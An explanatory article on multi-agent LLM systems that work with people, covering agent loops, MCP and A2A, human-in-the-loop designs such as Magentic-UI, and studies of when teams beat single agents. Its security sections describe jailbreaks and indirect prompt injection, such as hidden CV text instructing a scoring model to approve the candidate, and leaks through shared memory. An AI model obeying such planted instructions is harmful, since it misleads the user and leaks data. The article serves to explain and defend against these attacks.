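# Multi-agent LLM systems that work with people, and how they can be attacked

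## What is a multi-agent LLM system?

A multi-agent LLM system is a team of software agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), that divide a task and pass messages and work to one another. They usually work for a person who sets the task and approves some of their actions. Such a system differs from a chatbot in two ways that matter for safety. Its agents can act on files, mailboxes and websites, and much of the text each one receives comes from other agents or strangers rather than that person.

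### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software first converts the input text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to produce new tokens one at a time, and the software converts the new tokens back into text. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens it can handle at once.

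A model without tools can only write text. If a user asks it to move a meeting, it will list the steps for the user to carry out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this situation as the model's hands.

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act as well as answer. The program around the model builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another tool. Bolin notes that this may take hundreds of rounds.

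Codex sends the whole conversation, including tool results, to the model again on every round. All the information the agent has about its task is therefore text in its prompt. When that text grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this working text short-term memory. Long-term memory is what an agent stores outside the prompt, such as a record of which approaches worked, and loads into the prompt for a later task, which may be a month away.

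### Two weaknesses of every single agent

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its maker trained it to refuse. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists jailbreaks among the threats that an agent inherits from the model inside it. It adds that the damage can spread further than in a chatbot, because an agent's response influences what it does next. The survey dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the specific tricks of that period are a poor guide to current models. But an agent from any period inherits whatever vulnerability to jailbreaks its model has, because it is the same model with tools attached.

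The victim of indirect prompt injection is usually the user. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a way to hide instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, instructing the model to approve it for interview.

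A model can follow instructions contained in a CV because it receives its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, and no separate mechanism marks a passage as text to read but never obey. Codex, for example, starts with a list of items, each with a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the item should have. The server then turns the list into one prompt, and the labels become part of the same sequence. At each step, the model predicts a likely next token from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour higher-priority items, but this gives it only a tendency, which the right wording may still overcome.

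Databases used to have a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the command's structure before the user's input arrives, so the database can only treat the input as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same solution fails for LLMs. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar. In an email, "please forward the invoice to Anna" is both information about what the sender wants and an instruction.

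Another difficulty is that people sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds. Someone who asks for help with a to-do list in a shared file wants the agent to act on it. Removing every instruction from every document would prevent this kind of work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a more selective rule requires identifying the new instructions in the data and then deciding which of them the agent should follow.

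Researchers disagree about whether the weakness is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove mathematically that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats separation as an open research problem that may or may not have a solution. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

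Even if the proof holds, it rules out only a guarantee. A given attack could still have a low success rate on a given model, and the proof doesn't cover models with a different internal design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a more useful judgement for present systems, rating delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

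### When several agents count as a system

Agents exchange messages by having the output of one added to the prompt of another, which is also how they receive all other input. This alone doesn't define a team, because a single agent may also query its model many times and add the results to later prompts.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems, defines them as having at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, stored text, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models doesn't matter. Five agents that run on the same model can form a multi-agent system if each is a separate participant. An agent that samples its model ten times and keeps the most common answer is still one participant, and so is an agent that drafts a plan in one step and criticises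 it in the next. If a developer makes the critic a separate agent that the planner has to message, there are two participants, even if the model and the criticism stay the same.

Yang and colleagues worry that without this distinction, people will take any failure inside a team as evidence that teamwork caused it. Suppose an agent that reads web pages follows a planted instruction while working in a team. If it would have followed the same instruction alone, the team may have contributed nothing to the failure.

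The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) are open standards. MCP covers how an agent uses tools and data sources, and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It later donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). In the MCP specification, a server offers tools, and a client inside the agent's application calls them. The announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives a simple example of a call, which names the tool "search" and passes it one argument, "otters".

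Google launched A2A in April 2025, and it joined the same foundation in August 2026. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task, and the first agent returns the finished product as an "artifact". Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the called agent is opaque. The caller gets the card, a task number and status reports such as "working" or "input required", but never sees the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has adopted A2A to link its phone assistant Celia to the agents inside individual apps, so that Celia can hand a long job to an app's own agent.

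### An office assistant with five agents

An office assistant for one employee might consist of five agents: an orchestrator, a web reader, a file reader, a mail agent and a code runner. The orchestrator plans the task, assigns steps to the others and reads their reports. The other four are specialists, each with only the tools for its narrow role. For example, the web reader can fetch pages but can't access the employee's files, and the mail agent can send messages but can't run programs.

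Delegation is when the orchestrator passes a step to a specialist, and it often transfers authority along with the work. For example, the mail agent can't send an email for the employee unless it is allowed to use the employee's account. The five agents also have a shared memory, in this case a file of notes that all of them can read and that is kept from week to week.

Topology means who can message whom. The office assistant is a star, in which every message between specialists passes through the orchestrator in the middle. In a chain, the agents work in sequence, so the web reader might send its findings to the code runner, which then sends a result to the mail agent. In a mesh, agents message one another directly. Yang and colleagues also list rings and trees, and they treat topology as a security matter because it affects how far an attacker's influence can travel and which agents become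 important go-betweens. Luo and colleagues use broader categories, based on whether control is central, decentralised or mixed. In their scheme, the office assistant has central control, while teams that reach an answer by debate are decentralised.

In a harmless example of how the parts work together, the employee wants to know what it would cost to send three people to a trade fair. She asks the assistant to look up the ticket price, add two hotel nights per person at the rate in the travel budget, and email the total to a colleague in finance.

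Her request appears in the orchestrator's prompt, below its instructions and a list of the four specialists. The orchestrator's model produces a plan and a first message, which asks the web reader to find the ticket price on the fair's website and report the page's address. The web reader runs its own loop, with its own prompt. It calls a tool that fetches the page, and the page's full text goes into its prompt. That text may be several thousand words long, written by people the employee has never met. The web reader sends back one line saying that a ticket costs €240 and giving the page's address. The orchestrator never receives the page. It saves the line in shared memory in case the question comes up again.

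Next, the orchestrator requests the hotel rate from the file reader, which opens the travel budget and returns €130 a night. The orchestrator then sends both figures, the number of people and the number of nights to the code runner. The code runner writes and runs a two-line program and returns €1,500.

The orchestrator delegates to the mail agent last, asking it to send the colleague an email and giving it the colleague's name, the total and a sentence on how the total was reached. The mail agent prepares a draft, but this assistant requires action approval for outgoing mail, so everything pauses until the employee accepts the draft. After she accepts it, the mail agent sends the email and reports success, and the orchestrator tells her that the job is done.

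The exchange took twelve messages, including the approval request and the employee's reply. The employee wrote two and received two, and the other eight passed between agents. The ticket price in the email from her account came from a stranger's web page.

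## How are several agents arranged to work with a person?

The employee in the trade-fair example sent her request to the orchestrator and got her answer from it. She did not see the web reader and the code runner working. In other teams, the person talks to the specialists or does some of the steps herself. The arrangement matters for safety because it determines which mistakes the person could notice.

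### Who talks to the person

When one front agent hides the others, the person sees an ordinary chat. Huawei's assistant Celia is the front agent for a phone's owner, and it can pass a long job to the agent inside an app. The owner doesn't need to know which agents exist or what each is good at, but also can't tell which agent supplied which part of an answer. In the office assistant, a wrong ticket price from a web page would look the same as a correct hotel rate from the travel budget. If the agents communicate through A2A, even the front agent can't see how a specialist reached its answer.

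A triage agent reads the person's first message, chooses a specialist agent and gives it the conversation. OpenAI calls this a handoff in its Agents SDK, a library for programming agents. A shop might have one agent for refunds and another for deliveries. After a handoff to the refund agent, the customer talks to it directly, whereas a front agent would have stayed between them and relayed a report. The refund agent may also have powers that the triage agent lacked, such as paying out money. The customer may not notice the change unless the chat window shows a new name.

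In a group chat, several agents answer under their own names in one stream of messages. The person can see who wrote what and where the agents disagree, but has to read all of it. *PERSPECTRA* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative, a forum where the person picks which agents reply.

The person can also be a member of the team, and the orchestrator then assigns her steps as it would a specialist. Or she can supervise many sessions at once, each with its own agents, and visit only those where she is needed. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source prototype from Microsoft, combines both ideas and has most of the controls that a designer could give a person over a team.

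### Magentic-UI step by step

The team resembles the office assistant. An orchestrator directs one agent that operates a web browser, one that handles files, and one that writes and runs code. Developers can add more agents that use tools from MCP servers. The person is also listed as an agent, named UserProxy, and the software treats whatever she types as that agent's output.

Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. She and the orchestrator first agree on a plan, which is called co-planning. If her request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question before writing the plan. The plan is a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. She can edit the steps directly or describe a change in a message. In this example, she corrects the booking link and specifies where she wants to get on. The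 work starts only once she accepts the plan.

Magentic-UI's plan is in ordinary language so that the user can check it. A plan written as a computer program could contain branches and loops, but many users couldn't read it, so Magentic-UI's plans have no branches or parallel steps. A single step can involve many actions, and Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more within a step than its description entailed. A user who accepts the plan therefore hasn't seen every action that will follow from it.

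Co-tasking begins when the plan is running. In every round, the orchestrator fills in a short form called the progress ledger, which records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should do what next. If the plan needs to change, the new version goes back to the employee for approval. She can watch the agents' browser in the interface and take control of it at any time, for example to click on a different seat. She can then tell the agents what she changed. The orchestrator can also ask her for help, for example to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

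Action approval is a separate check that happens just before an agent acts. The developer labels each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible and always needs the person's approval, while scrolling is labeled never irreversible and goes ahead without it. Clicking a button falls in between, because one button may open a menu and another may place an order. For these actions, a separate language model judges whether the person needs to see the proposed action. The person can also list websites that the agents may visit without approval, or require approval for every action.

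For answer verification, Magentic-UI keeps a record, including screenshots, of what the agents did at each step of the plan. The employee can use it to confirm that the agents booked the right shuttle, or ask a follow-up question. If the question requires new actions, the system returns to planning.

She books the shuttle often, so she may want to save the steps for reuse. A language model reads the full record of the task, including her own messages, and writes a reusable plan from it. She can run this plan again as it is or attach it to a similar request. An optional setting lets the orchestrator look up saved plans automatically. Magentic-UI's memory holds only these plans, not her preferences or personal details.

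Multi-tasking lets her start another session, for example to summarise new research papers, while the booking continues. The software creates a new team for each session, and a marker in the side panel shows which session is waiting for her. Mozannar and colleagues think this is one of the main ways to benefit from agents that are still worse than people, because many agents can each complete part of a task and leave less for the person to finish. They add that the limit is how many agents one person can oversee.

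### How a text description controls interruptions

In Magentic-UI, the orchestrator chooses among the agents by reading a short description of each. The person is described in the same list, and there is no special rule for when to turn to her. According to her description, she gave the original task, shares a browser with the web agent and can't write or run code. The orchestrator may ask her to clarify the task or to help when the team is stuck, but it should do its best with the other agents first.

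Suppose the shuttle website returns an error. The error is added to the orchestrator's prompt, which also contains all the descriptions. Because the prompt includes an instruction to try the other agents first, the orchestrator will probably have the web agent try again. After a few failures, the situation matches the prompt's description of being stuck, and the orchestrator becomes more likely to ask the employee. Without the instruction to try the other agents first, it would probably ask sooner.

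This makes the behaviour easy to change but hard to tune. Mozannar and colleagues chose their wording through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption is the right choice. The model may also fail to follow the description. If the developer has labelled an action always irreversible, the program asks the person whatever the orchestrator's model outputs.

### How much a helpful user adds

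Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of a person's help by replacing the person with a language model that had no tools. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that have one short correct answer and require web searches, file reading or some programming. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without a user, the agents answered 30.3% of the questions correctly.

One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agents' GPT-4o, and had no extra information. With its help, the team reached 42.6%. Another ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each question, to imitate a person who knows the subject. This raised the score to 51.9%, although the team asked for help in only 10% of tasks, with an average of 1.1 requests in each of those tasks.

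Help during the task may not be the main reason the team improved so much with so little of the user's attention. When the team produced no answer, the simulated user gave one instead. This happened in 18% of tasks with the informed user, or about 29 questions. The whole improvement was 35 questions, so most of it could have come from these answers. The human-written plans also often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues worded the user's instructions to keep it from giving the answer away, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks in which the team gave the final answer.

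The gain from the stronger user has another possible explanation. When the whole team ran on o4-mini with no user, it scored 42.5% on GAIA's separate test questions. This isn't a proper comparison because the questions differ, but it suggests that a better model for the agents may have helped about as much as a better model in the role of the user. By July 2025, the best system on the GAIA leaderboard scored about 80% on the test questions, so a newer team might gain much less from the same help.

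Mozannar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. That would be right if real users were as attentive and well informed as the simulated one, but their study with actual people gives some reason to doubt that they are.

Twelve people who had never used Magentic-UI took part in that study. Each participant supervised three tasks at the same time in an hour-long session. The agents had to order a Hawaiian pizza, collect tuna appetizers from a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium. Participants talked through what they were doing, filled in questionnaires and were interviewed. The study had no comparison system and didn't measure whether anyone saved time.

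Magentic-UI scored 74.58 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Three quarters of the participants found it easy to use, but only 41.7% wanted to use it frequently. Seven participants edited plans to add personal preferences. Changes made during the task worked less reliably, and three participants were disappointed when the system didn't take theirs into account.

Participants checked the results very differently. One reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another only glanced at the answers as they appeared. Magentic-UI showed a third that the agents had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website. This participant remarked that using the site defeated the point, but decided to trust the answer anyway. The simulated user did nothing comparable to this.

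### Whether more ways to edit a plan lead to better plans

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested better editing tools for people who want to change plans during a task, using a prototype called AMBIPOM. AMBIPOM draws the plan as a diagram in which each box is a step for one agent and the arrows show which steps need the results of others. The user can run a single step and read its output. A planner running on GPT-4o assigns the steps to four specialists running on GPT-4o mini, which handle code, mathematics, web search and common sense.

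He et al. compared the full system with a basic version. In both, users could change boxes and arrows by hand or describe a change to the whole plan in words. The full system also let them give feedback on just a selected part of the plan, and it could merge boxes or split one with the help of the language model.

The participants were 13 volunteers from one industrial research lab, nearly all experienced with language models. Each used both versions, with the order balanced across participants, and answered four questions with each. One question was about the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. The participants started from a plan that might contain errors, which they had to fix.

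Participants answered 33 of 52 questions correctly (63.5%) with the full system and 37 of 52 (71.2%) with the basic one. A gap of four answers is far too small to conclude that the full system's extra tools did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Participants rated the mental effort of editing the diagram slightly lower with the full system, at 3.9 instead of 4.4 on a seven-point scale. The time per question was almost the same.

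An experiment by He and colleagues, without human participants, suggests one reason why the new tools didn't produce better plans. They gave the planner damaged plans with written instructions for repairing them. On arithmetic questions, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the planner rewrote the whole plan, but 54.5% of the time when it rewrote only the selected part. In the targeted version, the planner was given only that part and its connections to the rest, so it could produce a sensible piece that didn't fit the plan. The gap was widest when the repair meant merging parallel steps (76% against 2%), and almost as wide when a step was missing (86% against 12.8%). Targeted feedback did slightly better when the repair changed the wording of one step, and it always left the other steps alone. Users therefore had to judge which kind of change they were making,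 and then check that the revised part still fitted.

Early in a session, the participants examined intermediate results carefully, but later, as they got tired, they accepted outputs that looked plausible. Their trust in the model-assisted edits grew over the same period. He and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is verifying changes and fitting them into the plan, and they recommend automatic warnings when a change leaves a step without the input it needs.

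### Choosing the agents, or hearing from all of them

People doing research or studying may want agents' opinions more than their actions, and a team of agents can offer several opinions. Perspectra presents its agents as researchers from different fields, each with a profile and a collection of literature. The user can name the agents that should respond to a comment, open a separate thread for a side issue, or ask a particular agent for a hypothetical reply that agrees or disagrees. A map of the discussion shows which posts support or attack which others.

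Liu and colleagues compared Perspectra with a plain group chat, where users couldn't choose agents or open threads. Eighteen students and researchers used each system for 30 minutes to develop a research proposal, and half of them started with each system. They revised their proposals 5.35 times on average with Perspectra and 2.19 times with the group chat. One participant's group-chat proposal was largely copied from the agents, while the same person's additions with Perspectra were mostly their own notes.

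More revisions don't necessarily make a proposal better. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 rate each proposal before and after the session on seven-point scales. Clarity improved by 0.87 points with Perspectra and 0.39 with the group chat, and feasibility by 0.56 and 0.23. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in overall improvement (0.90 against 0.66) was not. Two researchers checked the ratings on ten pairs of drafts, but these were the five highest and five lowest, where agreement is easiest.

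It is also unclear how much of the effect came from being able to choose the experts. The agents in Perspectra had a set of moves for arguing, such as making a claim, rebutting one or asking a question, which the group-chat agents lacked. Participants said they liked the criticism and disagreement. A group chat whose agents argued in the same way might have produced many of the same revisions.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, studied whether several agents are better than one for this purpose. Over two weeks, 46 students read six short research papers, answered questions about each, received feedback and revised their answers. Fifteen students got feedback from three agents representing different disciplines, 15 got it from a single agent, and 16 got only a fixed reminder to improve their answers. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old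 model, generated the questions.

The students took a test on a new paper before and after the two weeks, and four doctoral students graded the tests without knowing which was which. Both groups with agents improved significantly, by 1.28 standard deviations with three agents and 1.18 with one. The group without agents showed no significant overall improvement. The one-agent and three-agent groups did not differ significantly, but with only 15 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

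The students did work differently. Twelve of those with three agents never highlighted or commented on the paper, compared with four of those with one agent. The three-agent group also spent more of its effort reacting to the agents' answers, although this comparison is a little unfair because only its interface had buttons for rating an answer or keeping an agent in the conversation. Eight students in that group felt that their analytical skills had improved, compared with two in the single-agent group. Four also complained that the feedback was nitpicking, which nobody in the single-agent group did, even though the agents used the same prompt. Objections that are useful from one agent can make a student doubt that any answer is good enough when three agents raise them in a row.

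Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of agents wasn't the only difference between their groups. The three agents' disciplines changed to suit each section of a paper, whereas the single agent kept one discipline from outside the student's own field. Any difference in results could therefore come from the choice of disciplines as well as the number of agents. The three agents also worked mostly in parallel and didn't discuss anything with one another, so the experiment tested the effect of receiving three opinions, not what a team that debates would add.

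### When several people share an agent

All of these systems serve one person at a time, and He and colleagues say their study did not explore collaboration between several users. But an office assistant is an obvious tool for a whole department to share. For example, the employee, her manager and a temporary worker might all use the same one, even though only the manager is allowed to see salaries or approve payments.

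The orchestrator now has to handle instructions from people who may disagree. The role labels in a prompt are little help because all users have the same label. If the manager wants the trade-fair budget kept confidential and the temporary worker asks for a summary of all current budgets, both requests arrive with the same priority. If the developer adds names and job titles to the messages, the model may follow the manager's instruction more often, but the temporary worker might still persuade it to reveal the budget.

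Shared memory can leak private information even when nobody is trying to get around the rules. The file of notes may contain a salary that the manager mentioned last week. If the software loads those notes into the prompt when the temporary worker asks a question, the salary can turn up in the answer. It is safer for the program around the model to check who is asking and load only the notes and tools that person is entitled to use, since an agent can't reveal information it never received. However, this makes the agent less useful. An assistant that can't read the manager's calendar can't find a time when all three are free, unless the program gives it a limited version, such as a list of free hours.

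Approval also gets more complicated when several people use the system. A sole user approves the actions they ask for, but if the temporary worker asks for a payment, the request for approval should go to the manager. The manager didn't take part in the conversation and may see only the amount and the recipient. To judge whether the payment makes sense, she also needs to know who asked for it, why, and where the agent found the account number. Without that information, her approval is a weak check that delays the payment.

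### How often to ask

Even a single user has to decide how many interruptions to accept. In the Magentic-UI study, half of the participants thought the agent didn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart. Three objected to having to approve a new plan right after requesting the change themselves. But two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary, and several wanted to be asked before a payment. Five wanted the agent to ask more about their preferences, such as their budget when it was looking for restaurants.

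Fewer approvals would suit how most people hope to use such a system. One participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Another felt able to let tasks run in the background because the system seemed to have so many safeguards. That confidence depends on the approvals, which only work if someone reads them. This is harder to count on when the person has just come back from something else and three sessions are waiting.

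A designer could reasonably drop the approval for adding a pizza to the shopping cart, since that is easy to undo. But if the agent has chosen the wrong pizza, the customer is next asked whether to pay, and she has to notice for herself that the order is wrong.

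## Why use several agents instead of one?

The office assistant used five agents and twelve messages to price a trip to a trade fair. One agent with the same tools could have done the job in a single loop, probably at a lower cost. Developers who use several agents anyway usually have one or more of five reasons.

### What a team could do better

Several agents can search at the same time. An orchestrator that needs facts about forty companies can give ten to each of four specialists, while a single agent tends to work through the list in order.

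Each agent also has its own context window. Models become less reliable as the prompt grows, especially if the useful passage is surrounded by irrelevant text. A specialist agent can read fifty pages and return one paragraph, which keeps the orchestrator's prompt short and lets the team read more than fits in any one window.

Specialised roles and tools narrow each agent's choices. An agent with thirty tools has thirty tool descriptions in its prompt, and it may pick the wrong tool. An email agent with two tools is less likely to make that mistake, and its instructions can cover email in detail. Developers also divide tools among agents for security, because an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have.

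Agents can check one another's work. When a model has just argued for an answer, the argument is part of its prompt and makes the model more likely to keep supporting that answer. A checker with a fresh prompt doesn't have this problem, although it may still make the same mistake if it runs on the same model.

Finally, the agents may belong to different organisations. When Huawei's Celia passes a job to the agent inside an app, the app's maker can keep its tools and customer data to itself. A single agent doing both jobs would need access that neither company is likely to grant. Benchmark comparisons have little bearing on this reason, but the other four are claims about speed or quality, which experiments can test.

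### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the star-shaped system behind Claude's Research feature. The orchestrator writes a plan and saves it outside its prompt, because the software truncates prompts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five specialists, which search in parallel, and waits for all of them to report. If something is missing, it can start more. When the research is complete, another agent goes through the report and finds the source for each claim.

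In Anthropic's own test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 specialists scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Willison (2025), a developer who had doubted that teams were worth the complexity, wrote that Anthropic's account had persuaded him. He had already noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, hands some research tasks to a sub-agent.

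The test questions are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The 90.2% is also a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The team probably also used more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic reports that one agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about fifteen times as many as a chat, which makes a team's use almost four times that of one agent. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

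This could still be a good reason to use several agents, because a single agent may be unable to use four times as many tokens well. Its context window fills up, and one long search can get stuck on a bad lead.

Early versions of the system divided the work poorly. They started as many as 50 specialists for a simple question. When the orchestrator gave the specialists a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic then changed the orchestrator's prompt so that every specialist gets an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. The prompt now recommends one agent and three to ten tool calls for finding a simple fact. Anthropic considers most programming a poor fit for teams of agents, because fewer parts of it can run in parallel than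 in research.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams under more controlled conditions. The first version of their study covered 180 configurations and four benchmarks, and the latest, from April 2026, covers 260 and six. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The models ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested five arrangements:

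- A single agent does everything in one loop.
- In an independent team, three agents work without any contact, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a star, which Kim and colleagues call centralised, an orchestrator directs three specialists for up to five rounds and checks their reports.
- In a mesh, which they call decentralised, three agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus.
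- A hybrid is a star in which the specialists can also exchange some messages directly.

All arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also tried to match the budgets by giving the single agent more rounds of work, to make up for a team's agents working in parallel. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower two of the teams scored relative to it.

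| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent team | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Email, calendar and other office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
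| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The mesh did best on web search (+9.2%) and office work (+5.6%) but lost 41.5% on PlanCraft. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

The logs help explain the two extremes. For a question about a merger, one specialist agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, all without waiting for one another. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. In the star arrangement, one agent was assigned to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, and messages about the other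 two used up the budget.

Coordination also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns, *T*, to the number of agents, *n*:

$$T = 2.72 \times (n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six. The paper concludes that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. But the fit uses averages across very different teams, and in a separate test Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

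The budgets seem to have been matched only for reasoning tokens. Kim and colleagues say all systems had the same total of these, on average 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the star, although the two had almost equal success rates overall (46.6% and 46.3%). Both can be true only if the star used about three times as many tokens of some other kind, perhaps for reading messages. The gain in finance may therefore come partly from the extra tokens. The star's loss in PlanCraft looks worse, because it had extra tokens there too.

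The two programming benchmarks are also small, with only 20 tasks each per configuration, so a single result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### How much teams multiply errors

In a January Google Research blog post about the first version of the study, Kim and Liu (2026) reported that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and stars amplify them 4.4 times. They described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The latest version of the study gives 7.8 for the mesh and 5.1 for the hybrid, but it defines the measure as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the logs.

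A simpler measure, the team's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's, gives factors of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a factor of 1.18. So the 17.2 doesn't mean that a team gives seventeen times as many wrong answers. The larger measure also had no significant relationship with success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other properties of the teams.

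It still makes sense that the independent team did worst, because its last step joins three outputs without comparing them, so a wrong figure from one agent goes straight into the answer. An orchestrator can notice that two reports disagree, or that one has left out something the task mentioned. The rate of such omissions was 15.8% to 25.2% with single agents and 8.3% with the star. More communication didn't always help. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in the star, 3.2% in the mesh and 12.4% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

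### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement will do. Its inputs include the language model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explains 37.3% of the variation in success among configurations that it wasn't fitted to, or 41.3% with a different measure of ability. The January blog post gave 51.3% for the version with four benchmarks, so adding two more made prediction considerably harder. With only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents as inputs, the statistical model still explains 36.0%, so these basic facts provide most of its explanatory power.

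The statistical model does better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule that used only the language model's ability. But the statistical model had been fitted to other data from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer language models on BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), the statistical model chose the hybrid every time, but a star or a mesh always did better.

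Kim and colleagues found that teams help less when a single agent already does well, and this finding held up best in their statistical checks. They put the threshold at a success rate of about 45%. Above it, there is less left to gain, but the coordination overhead remains. A strong model can still benefit from a team. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 36% of the questions correctly alone and 50% in its best team. GPT-5.2 went from 45% to 48%, a difference of three questions out of a hundred that could easily be chance. The benefit depends on how often the model fails at the task, which a developer can find out by running one agent first.

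### When the thinking budget is equal

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget more tightly by limiting thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model produces while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. It compared one agent with five kinds of team on multi-hop questions, which require the model to connect several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

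With 500 thinking tokens per question, the single agent averaged 39.0%. Two agents that answered and then criticised each other averaged 38.0%, and a chain of agents averaged 37.6%. A role-playing team with two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic averaged 36.5%. It is fair to conclude from these small gaps that the teams added nothing, but not that they did much harm. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every token budget except 100, which is too few tokens for the models to reason usefully.

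Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on one set of questions in the debate (66.0%) than alone (60.0%). But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's interface doesn't enforce the thinking budget reliably. A team, which calls the model several times, produced more visible reasoning than one agent under the same nominal limit. This extra reasoning may explain some of the apparent advantage of teams.

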